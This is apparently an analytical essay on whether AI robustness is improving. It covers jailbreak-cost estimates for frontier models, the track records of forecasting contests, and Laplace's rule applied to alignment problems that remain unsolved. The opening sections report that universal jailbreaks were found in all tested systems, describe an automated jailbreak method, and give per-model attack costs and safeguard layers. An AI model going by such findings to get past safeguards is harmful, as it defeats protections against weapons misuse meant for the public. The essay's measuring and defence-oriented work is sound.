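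Some groups tried to improve the definitions in late 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The proposal is based on CVSS, a scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that gives models credit for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, so a model can't get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

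### What it costs to get past the safeguards

Practical risk depends on how much time, money and skill an attacker needs, and by that standard there has been clear progress. The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, the time rose about 40-fold between two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, from 10 minutes to 7 hours according to Davies.

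The institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. In February 2026 it announced an automated method that produced such jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

The newest cost estimates are from FAR.AI, the research organisation that produced the study of Go defences. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), its researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. They estimated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would need to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical or cyber attacks.

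| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas, $24 for cyber attacks alone |

The two strongest models had several layers of protection, built through more than a year of steady investment. Such layers can include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its reasoning. In 2025, FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* had reported critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, earlier models from the same two companies. The two sets of tests weren't identical, but the results improved.

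It has also impressed Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, who co-wrote the Go and language-model studies above and has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade. A July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, describes him as having been "fairly bearish" until recently about defences against catastrophic misuse.

The $14,000 figure measures search effort with one set of tools, and a skilled attacker might do much better. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker and left some known attacks out of the test. For some models, expert help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. Many image defences also looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

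More recent models still sometimes fail. The testing company Gray Swan measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put that chance at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons.

These are low rates for one attempt, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. At 5.7%, it would take about 12. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may notice the failures and close the account, so these numbers only illustrate how a system can do well on average but badly in the worst case.

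Developers can also repair safeguards after an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Such a fix protects users but doesn't prevent new jailbreaks, much as KataGo's practice positions stopped the old opponent but not later ones.

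The best-protected models have become substantially harder in practice for a determined attacker to misuse. The total risk has probably fallen by less, if it has fallen at all, because more capable models make a successful attack more dangerous and an attacker can usually choose which model to attack. In July 2026, choosing a less protected model could reduce the estimated cost of an attack from over $14,000 to $58. FAR.AI argues that this gap is fixable because every weakness it found already has a known defence, so closing it depends more on the companies with weak safeguards than on any scientific advance.

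## How well did forecasters predict progress on robustness?

Forecasters overestimated how quickly image classifiers would become robust, but by much less than they underestimated progress in language models. Most of the evidence for the overestimate comes from a single contest.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The participants predicted the best score achieved on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in a short video. The fourth benchmark was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

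Between 60 and 70 people took part. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four years, or about $20 per person for each yearly question. Participants gave a probability distribution rather than a single number. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected reward for stating what they believe. One such rule penalizes people by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

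The first results came in on June 30, 2022. The last column shows whether the result fell inside the range the forecasters had given a 90% probability.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | no |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | no |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | yes |
| Robust CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | yes |

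Robustness was the only benchmark to fall short of its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving quickly and safety properties slowly.

Rebuffi and colleagues had posted the 66.6% result in March 2021, five months before the contest, so the record didn't move in the contest's first year. Forecasters' error on robustness was a tenth the size of their error on MATH, but it equaled the entire gain they had expected.

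The robustness record passed 70.4% in February 2023, about eight months later than forecast. On MATH, the forecasters expected 52% in June 2025, but a model came within two points of that three years earlier.

A year without progress on robustness should not have been very surprising in 2021. The record had risen in jumps, with long gaps between them. In about 40% of the ten-month periods between June 2017 and August 2021, it rose only slightly or not at all. A forecaster who noticed this might have given a 40% probability to little or no change and spread the remaining 60% over gains of several points.

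The MATH result also came in a jump. Minerva, a Google language model announced on the day the forecasts came due, scored 50.3%, up from a previous best of about 7%. If the contest had closed a day earlier, MATH would have finished almost six points below its forecast, a bigger shortfall than the one on robustness. The contrast between fast progress on capabilities and slow progress on safety would then have been much less clear.

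### Were these forecasters simply bad at it?

The prizes were small, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made some of the ranges too narrow. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, later guessed that without the limit, the MMLU result would have had a 40% chance of falling inside his 90% range. He thought the MATH result would almost certainly still have been far outside what he expected.

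Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group was better paid than the other forecasters and used software without that limit. The 50.3% reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, so it had given only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher. Low pay and clumsy software therefore can't be the main reason forecasters underestimated progress on MATH.

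Researchers might not have done better than the forecasters. Steinhardt thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were aggressive when he first saw them, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

The robustness forecast had no comparable check, since Steinhardt's 2023 review covered only MATH and MMLU. The Hypermind forecasters had again badly underestimated progress on MMLU, but this time the MATH result fell within their range. Steinhardt's own forecasts, published in July 2022, did well. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

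The leaderboard gives the robustness record on each of the contest's dates:

| Date | Record robust accuracy | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 66.56% | – |
| June 2023 | 70.69% | 4.1 |
| June 2024 | 73.71% | 3.0 |
| June 2025 | 73.71% | 0 |

The gain in the contest's second year was slightly larger than the gain forecasters had expected for the first, so the 2022 result alone makes progress look slower than it was. The forecasters still look too optimistic over the whole period. Their forecast of 70.4% by June 2022 implied gains of about 4.4 points a year, but the average from August 2021 to June 2025 was 1.8 points a year.

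### What the early trend predicted

Extending the early trend produced a much larger error. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini (2024) charted the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, starting with the results available when that set of attacks came out in 2020. Progress up to then had looked roughly linear, which had made Carlini "pretty optimistic". Extending the trend gave "something like 90% accuracy by now". When Carlini gave the talk at the *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024) in July of that year, the record was 73.71%.

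Bartoldson and colleagues estimate the human level at about 90%, so the trend pointed to human-level robustness by the summer of 2024.

The leaderboard's figures are enough to repeat the exercise. The record rose from 44.04% in June 2017 to 65.87% in October 2020, a gain of 21.83 points in 40 months, or 0.55 a month. At that rate, the remaining 24.13 points to 90% would take another 44 months, until June 2024.

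A straight line eventually passes 100%, which is impossible. Carlini dealt with this by using a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with its log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

An accuracy of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. The scale has no upper end, so a line drawn on it can rise forever without reaching 100%. It also allows for the last few points being harder to gain than the middle ones. The calculation for the robustness record is:

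- June 2017: ln(0.4404 ÷ 0.5596) = −0.24
- October 2020: ln(0.6587 ÷ 0.3413) = 0.66
- Pace: 0.90 in 40 months, or 0.27 a year
- Still needed for 90%: 2.20 − 0.66 = 1.54, or 5.7 years

This line reaches 90% in mid-2026, two years later than the straight line. It gives 84% for July 2024, which is closer to the actual result but still ten percentage points too high.

The extrapolation depends heavily on which records it includes. When AutoAttack appeared in early 2020, the best score was the 59.53% that Carmon and colleagues had posted in May 2019. A line from June 2017 to that point is steeper, while leaving out models trained on extra real photographs gives a flatter one. The table shows the July 2024 prediction from each choice.

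| Records used | Straight line | Log-odds line |
|---|---|---|
| All models, June 2017 to May 2019 | 101% | 89% |
| All models, June 2017 to October 2020 | 90% | 84% |
| Models without extra photographs, June 2017 to October 2020 | 72% | 71% |
| Actual record | 73.71% | 73.71% |

The 89% in the first row is probably close to the calculation behind Carlini's remark, since it uses a logit scale and the data available in early 2020. More surprisingly, the third row shows that someone who had followed only the models trained without extra photographs would have predicted 71% or 72%. That was slightly too pessimistic because synthetic images later sped up progress in that series.

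The table weakens the claim that progress on robustness fell far below its trend, since progress fell far below one trend but kept up with another for almost four years. That is not enough to conclude that trend forecasting worked. Few people in 2020 would have ignored the best models on the leaderboard, and by April 2026 the same two lines had reached 76% and 79%, above a record that had not changed.

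Carlini told the workshop that progress had "plateaued", which seems a little strong given that the record had risen by 14 points since early 2020. He also pointed out that researchers had written over nine thousand papers on the problem in ten years, so a forecast based on the amount of effort would probably have been too optimistic as well.

Lines fitted to later data give a wide range of dates. A log-odds line through the records of October 2020 and April 2024 reaches 90% in 2035. Moving the endpoint to April 2026, to include the two years without a new record, delays that date to 2043. Neither line can show whether the record stalled because the problem is hard or because teams stopped submitting models.

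### A forecast for attackers without limits

Forecasters have also predicted when a harder goal would be met. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, 77 people answered the question *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* Their combined median was August 2026. They put a quarter of the probability before late July 2024 and a quarter after early July 2029, including about a sixth after the end of 2030.

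In April 2026, four months before the median date, the best network on the leaderboard still misclassified more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images, even when attackers could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. It is very unlikely, then, that anyone met the harder goal by August. This is only slight evidence against the forecasters, because they had given even odds that it would take longer. Their one-in-four chance of success by mid-2024 looks worse, and it was far too high if the goal was anything like general image recognition.

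### Do forecasters usually underestimate AI?

The Hypermind contest suggests that people underestimate progress on capabilities and overestimate progress on safety. Other tournaments support the claim about capabilities, at least until about 2022, but contain almost no evidence about safety.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a set that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The forecasts as a whole had no bias towards fast or slow progress, but the errors differed by type of question. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They probably also overestimated economic indicators slightly.

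Prieto also noticed that when forecasts were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic. The true value was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Forecasters may tend to underestimate the chance that something will stop improving, as the robustness record did in 2021 and again in 2024.

A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that later occurred:

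| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four are capabilities, and both groups underestimated them, but they were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million.

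So forecasters have also overestimated progress outside AI safety. Green hydrogen and carbon capture have little in common with adversarial robustness except slow progress, and it would be easy to invent an explanation for that after the fact.

Two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did surprisingly well in this tournament. Individual forecasters didn't beat either method across the 38 questions that had resolved. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a great deal, but even the medians didn't beat trend extrapolation. Predicting no change would have been exactly right for robustness in June 2022, but wrong by more than 43 points on MATH.

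By 2025, forecasters had mostly stopped underestimating capabilities, at least if they followed AI closely. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict five benchmark scores for the end of that year, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, published a comparison of the predictions with the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
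|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five medians were almost exact. The survey mainly reached people who already expected rapid progress, and half of them thought that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Unsurprisingly, their forecasts were less cautious than those from 2021 and 2022. Yet even this group predicted only about half the revenue that leading AI companies actually had.

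Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, much as they had on robustness. While the survey was open, a new model raised the best score to about 72%, and some participants argued that benchmark scores rise quickly from there until they are close to the maximum. The score ended at about 81%. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's questions may be faulty, so it too has a ceiling below 100%, but that doesn't fully explain the gap between forecast and result. People seem to expect a quick finish when scores are in the middle of the scale, roughly where CIFAR-10 robustness was in 2021.

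### How much can one robustness benchmark show?

By itself, the Hypermind result is weak evidence that people overestimate progress on safety. One of the four benchmarks fell short of its forecast, and if that one were picked at random, there would be a one in four chance of it being robustness. The result was also inside the forecasters' 90% range, so it doesn't show that their distribution was wrong. The later years add less evidence than they appear to, because the contest's four yearly questions all track the same record, and a single paper in April 2024 determined the answer to two of them.

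Among these contests, the robustness questions are the only ones that concern a safety property and have a known outcome, and CIFAR-10 is a rather indirect measure of safety. The AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlights are all about capabilities. The 2025 survey covered dangerous capabilities, revenue and public concern, but not how well any safety method would work.

A better reason to think the contrast might be real is that MMLU scores can rise when developers build better general-purpose language models, even if nobody is working on MMLU. In 2022 Steinhardt predicted that MMLU gains would come this way, and in 2023 GPT-4 set the new record without any training aimed at the benchmark. Robustness rarely improves this way, even in superhuman Go programs and larger language models. Forecasters who extrapolate from the general pace of AI will therefore tend to be too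 optimistic about problems that need dedicated work.

If this explanation is right, whether general progress helps with a problem matters more than whether the problem is labeled "safety". Better models might help with some safety problems but not with some capabilities. Even CIFAR-10 robustness doesn't fit the explanation perfectly, because its later records relied partly on better image generators from outside the field.

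More evidence about forecasters' accuracy will be hard to collect. A forecasting question needs a score that everyone accepts on the day it resolves, and Rando and colleagues argue that robustness has become harder to evaluate with the move to language models. At the Vienna workshop, Carlini claimed he could judge an image defence in two days and doubted that anyone in the world could do the same for a language model. A forecasting contest about language-model safeguards might therefore end in disagreement over whether the defence had worked.

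A good record on short-term questions also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate.

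## How can years without a solution be turned into a probability?

For many alignment problems, forecasters have no benchmark score whose trend they could extend, and know only that people have tried for some years without success. A standard formula turns such a run of failures into a probability, but when the run is as short as 12 years, that probability depends mostly on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

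For example, suppose adversarial robustness counts as solved when a model matches human accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate at roughly 90%. Counting from 2014, researchers have tried for 12 years without reaching that accuracy.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the formula in the eighteenth century to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. To apply it to research, we treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Laplace started by assuming that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

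For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p is 1 ÷ (n + 1), and for n + 1 failures it is 1 ÷ (n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that another year fails after n have failed, (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Therefore

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

After 12 failures, that is 1/14, or 7.1%.

Laplace's assumption suits research badly, because it implies even odds of success in the very first year. The Beta(1, β) distribution is more flexible. It gives p the density β(1 − p)^(β − 1), which is Laplace's assumption when β is 1 and favours small values of p when β is larger. The chance of success in the first year is 1 ÷ (β + 1). The chance of n failures in a row is now β ÷ (β + n), and the same division as before gives

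chance of success within m more years = m ÷ (β + n + m)

The table applies this to three starting beliefs.

| First-year chance | β | Ten-year chance at the start | Next-year chance after 12 failures | Ten-year chance after 12 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 90.9% | 7.1% | 43.5% |
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 16.9% | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 3.2% | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The same 12 years without a solution produce ten-year forecasts from 3.1% to 43.5%, depending on the starting estimate. Those years barely change the forecast of someone who began with 1 in 50, lowering the ten-year chance only from 16.9% to 14.1%. The failures start to matter when n is about as large as β. After 200 failed years, the first two rows would almost agree, at 4.7% and 3.9%.

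Treating each year as one trial is also arbitrary. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. If the decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. If each year is a trial, the chance is 52%. The paper recommends a continuous-time version, in which the chance of success within t more years, after T years without one, is t ÷ (T + t). For robustness, this gives a 45.5% chance of success within ten years, close to the 43.5% from Laplace's rule with yearly trials.

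Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version is too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. Both may well be true of robustness. The Beta formula gives the same answer in any unit of time, as long as the forecaster converts β too. Counting in months instead of years, for example, multiplies m, n and β by 12.

### Choosing the starting belief from other cases

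Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, proposed taking the first-trial chance from reference classes. The work was for Open Philanthropy, and its subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. A forecaster using the method chooses a start date, a definition of a trial, a first-trial chance, and a number v that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial chance is 1 in N, then after n failures

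chance of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (N + n ÷ v)

With v = 1, this is the Beta formula above. Davidson considers values between 0.5 and 1 reasonable. If the first-year chance is 1 in 50, then after 12 years of failure it falls to 1 in 74 with v = 0.5, compared with 1 in 62 with v = 1.

These are the reference classes and the first-year chances that Davidson drew from them:

| Reference class | First-year chance |
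|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 50 (optimistic), 1 in 300 (conservative) |
| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | below 1 in 100, or more strictly below 1 in 300 |
| Technology that transforms work and society | below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjecture | about 1 in 170 |

The first row is based on 11 successful projects with a median duration of 75 years. The conservative figure is an attempt to correct for the failed projects this list leaves out. Davidson thought this class was the most relevant to AGI and mathematical conjectures the least, although the conjectures had the best data. He chose 1 in 300 as his central figure for AGI. An alignment subproblem is a smaller goal than AGI, so its figure should probably be higher, but the table doesn't show how much higher.

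By design, the method leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to a solution. The rise in robust accuracy from 44% to 74% doesn't change the calculation, because 74% still counts as a failure. This discards a lot of information about CIFAR-10, where forecasters can at least extend a trend, but less about a problem with no agreed measure of progress.

### Counting effort instead of years

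A problem is more likely to be solved in a year when a thousand people work on it than in a year when ten do. The simplest way to account for this is to define a trial as a fixed amount of effort, such as one researcher working for a year. A calendar year with ten times the usual effort then counts as ten ordinary years. With β = 49 and 12 ordinary years of failure, the chance of success in that year is 14.1% instead of 1.6%.

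This assumes the thousandth researcher is as useful as the first. Davidson preferred to define a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, which builds in diminishing returns. If each of the past 12 years had one unit of effort, an ordinary thirteenth year raises the total from 12 to 13, or about 8 successive increases of 1%. A year with ten times the effort raises it from 12 to 22, or about 61 increases, so it counts as about 7.6 ordinary years. A year with a hundred times the effort counts as only about 28.

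Computation can be counted in the same way. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years as trials, 8% with researcher-years, and about 15% with the computation used for the largest AI system. The last two estimates are higher because researcher-years and computation were growing quickly, so more trials would fit into the remaining years. These figures date from 2021 and, by design, don't account for what AI systems could already do.

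If we count trials by research effort instead of years, forecasting robustness also requires predicting future effort. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has no entries dated 2025 or 2026, so those two years may hardly count as trials. Discounting them makes the past record less discouraging, but if researchers stay away, the next ten years will contain fewer trials too.

### How long mathematical conjectures have stayed open

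Mathematics is a convenient source of data because we usually know when a conjecture was proposed and, if it has been settled, when that happened. In 2010, Arbesman and Courtland used the waiting times for 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Critics pointed out that a sample of solved problems leaves out the ones that are taking longest.

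*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) includes open conjectures as well as settled ones. It uses 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list that had usable dates, 60 of which had been settled. A constant rate of 1% settled per year fitted the data reasonably well, which means an average wait of 100 years.

AI Impacts, a research group, collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the group analyzed them with a Kaplan–Meier estimator. For each age, this method takes the conjectures known to have stayed open that long and finds the share that mathematicians settled at that age. A conjecture that is 30 years old and still open counts as a survivor up to age 30 and then leaves the sample, so the method can include open problems without guessing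 whether or when they will be settled. The resulting curve had a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6% chance of resolution per year, which is the source of Davidson's 1 in 170.

Over ten years, the two rates give chances of 9.5% and 5.8%. Neither figure depends on how long a problem has been open. If we knew the rate was exactly 1% a year, 12 failed years would be no reason to change the forecast. Failures lower the forecast under Laplace's rule only because the rate is unknown, and a long run of them suggests the problem is one of the hard ones.

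The data are too poor to show that a conjecture's age has no effect on its chance of being solved. The number of mathematicians grew over the same centuries, and more people working on old problems could have hidden a decline in the chance of solving them. Hisano and Sornette also found that several other distributions fitted about equally well. They concluded that the data were too few and the process too changeable for a meaningful result.

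Hisano and Sornette nevertheless gave a best guess of 41% for P versus NP being solved by 2024, which looks too high. A constant 1% chance a year gives only 11% over the 12 years from 2012, when the problem was known to be open. It gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. The match may be a coincidence, because Hisano and Sornette say they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians. But a forecast made in 2012 should not include the chance of success in years that had already passed. The problem is still open, which slightly favors the lower estimate.

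Both samples contain only conjectures famous enough for Wikipedia. A problem that someone solves within a few years rarely becomes famous, so the true rate for all conjectures is probably higher. Bergal mentions a bias in the other direction, since people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it. The rates are also hard to apply to alignment because Hisano and Sornette counted a conjecture as settled if someone proved it wrong. By that standard, a proof that no reliable lie detector for AI systems can exist would count as settling a question, but it would not give anyone a lie detector.

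Sempere (2023) is testing Laplace's rule in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, which lists 206 open conjectures and uses the rule to predict how many will be settled. The 90% ranges are 6 to 16 within three years, 11 to 24 within five and 23 to 40 within ten. If each conjecture instead had a constant 1% chance of being settled each year, about 20 would be settled in ten years, and at 0.6% about 12 would be. The ten-year count could in principle show which prediction is closest.

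### Which reference class?

Any problem belongs to many reference classes. Robustness on CIFAR-10 is a machine-learning benchmark, a security problem and an open scientific question, and these classes have very different histories. A forecaster who wants a particular answer can usually find a class that gives it. Forecasters also have to judge how closely a given alignment problem resembles robustness.

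The sensible response is to use several classes, give each a weight, and then adjust the weights according to how well each one predicted the record so far. Take the three starting beliefs from the first table and weight them equally. They gave 12 straight failures probabilities of 7.7%, 80% and 96% respectively. By Bayes' rule, the new weights are in proportion to those numbers:

| First-year chance | Weight at the start | Weight after 12 failures | Ten-year chance |
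|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 33% | 4% | 43.5% |
| 1 in 50 | 33% | 44% | 14.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 33% | 52% | 3.1% |
| Weighted average | – | – | 9.6% |

Without the adjustment, the average would be 20.2%. So the record helps discredit the most optimistic belief, but it barely helps distinguish 1 in 50 from 1 in 300, since both made 12 failures likely. The forecaster still has to weigh those two by judgement. Davidson acknowledges that the weights in the AGI forecast came from intuition.

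Forecasters' track records are not much help either. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that if an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, people who always predict 0% will have the best record until the year it happens.

### Choosing a problem because it stalled

If twenty research problems each have an even chance of being solved within 12 years, about ten will still be open at the end. Someone who then picks one of those ten as a cautionary example could conclude from its 12 years of failure that such problems are very hard, even though researchers solved about half of them in that time. Adversarial robustness is well known among alignment researchers partly because progress on it has been slow, so this selection bias is a serious objection to basing a forecast on robustness alone.

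Adversarial robustness wasn't chosen entirely in hindsight, however. Yudkowsky named robust machine learning as a critical difficulty in 2018, and Steinhardt's group included it in a forecasting contest in 2021. The CIFAR-10 record was still rising in both years, and quickly in 2018. This only slightly weakens the charge that the example was picked because it failed, since both had reasons to choose a problem they thought mattered for safety and might be difficult.

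A better protection is to write the list of problems before anyone knows the outcomes. FrontierMath did this for open problems in mathematics, and proposers and referees graded each problem's importance in advance. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), 10 of the 49 had been solved by autumn 2026, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. The solved problems included 6 of the 22 graded "moderately interesting" and 1 of the 3 graded "breakthrough".

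At 1% a year, 49 problems would produce about one solution every two years. Most of these problems are less famous than the conjectures on Wikipedia, and AI has changed the pace, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But the list is a good model because it includes the easy problems that nobody would remember afterwards. Someone could build a similar list for machine learning by taking every open problem named in a survey from, say, 2014 and checking what became of each.

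### When the problem changes

Counting failed years also assumes that researchers worked on the same problem throughout, which they did not in adversarial robustness. The term covers work on spam filter attacks in 2004, invisible changes to photographs in 2014 and jailbreaks of language models today. If people redefine the problem as something harder after each success, it will always look unsolved.

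Deciding whether a problem counts as solved can be difficult even in mathematics, where problems are stated exactly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) draws on a website that lists the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Two of the three parts of problem 12 now have answers, and only a variant of problem 138 has been solved. Both problems are still listed as open.

A problem labelled "open" may already have been solved. Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, explain that on the Erdős problems site the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched for a published solution and didn't find one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to screen 700 Erdős problems with that label and reported 13 successes. Some of the 13 were old solutions that the AI found in the literature, and nobody had independently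 checked that all 700 problems were open, so 13 in 700 is not a success rate for solving open problems.

The remedy is to fix the wording, the threshold and the start date, and to start a new count whenever the wording changes. For robustness, a suitable wording would be "90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the best known attacks". The start date matters less if the starting belief is cautious. If the count begins in 2004 instead of 2014, the chance of a solution in the next ten years drops from 43.5% to 30.3% under Laplace's rule, but only from 14.1% to 12.3% if the first-year chance is set at 1 in 50.

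### What if there is no solution?

Every version of the formula so far makes eventual success certain, because m ÷ (β + n + m) approaches 1 as m grows, whatever has happened before. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses the mirror image of this problem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but Laplace's rule still gives zero probability that it holds for every even number above 2. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving the general law its own nonzero probability from the start.

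The same repair works for the law "every attempt will fail". Let q be the initial probability that no solution exists. After n failures it becomes

q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × β ÷ (β + n))

The forecast is then the chance that a solution exists, multiplied by the chance of finding it in time. After 12 failures, this gives:

| Initial chance that no solution exists | First-year chance if one does | Chance now that none exists | Ten-year chance of success |
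|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 2 | 59% | 17.8% |
| 10% | 1 in 50 | 12% | 12.4% |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 93% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 1 in 50 | 55% | 6.3% |

In the last two rows, the person who expected quick success ends up with the more pessimistic forecast. Twelve failures are strong evidence that a problem isn't solvable if a solvable one should have been solved in the first year or two, but they are unremarkable if solvable problems usually take decades. Davidson noticed the same effect for AGI. With a first-year chance of 1 in 10, 64 years of failure raise the probability that AGI is impossible from 20% to 67%. Davidson found such large updates implausible and took them as a strong reason to prefer first-year chances below 1 in 20.

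The right value of q depends on what counts as a solution. It should be high for 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the present rules, since some attacks change what the picture shows, and low for the human level, because people presumably reach it.

### Years and problems that are not independent

Research accumulates, so one year's chance of success depends on what earlier years achieved. If a solution needs several discoveries in sequence, the yearly chance is tiny at first and rises with each discovery. One critic of the model, responding to *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argued that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability.

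Davidson defends the trials as only a device for spreading probability over the total effort required, and argues that more realistic versions give similar answers. One version required a series of steps, with the overall chance of success in the first century held fixed. After about 50 years, the annual chances in the two models were within a factor of about 2 of each other.

With ten steps, the annual chance of success stayed below that of the simple model for roughly the first 50 years. This is less of a concern for AGI, which researchers have pursued since 1956, than for a problem that is 12 years old. If robustness needs a long series of discoveries, the simple formula is probably too optimistic about the next decade, unless researchers have already made most of them.

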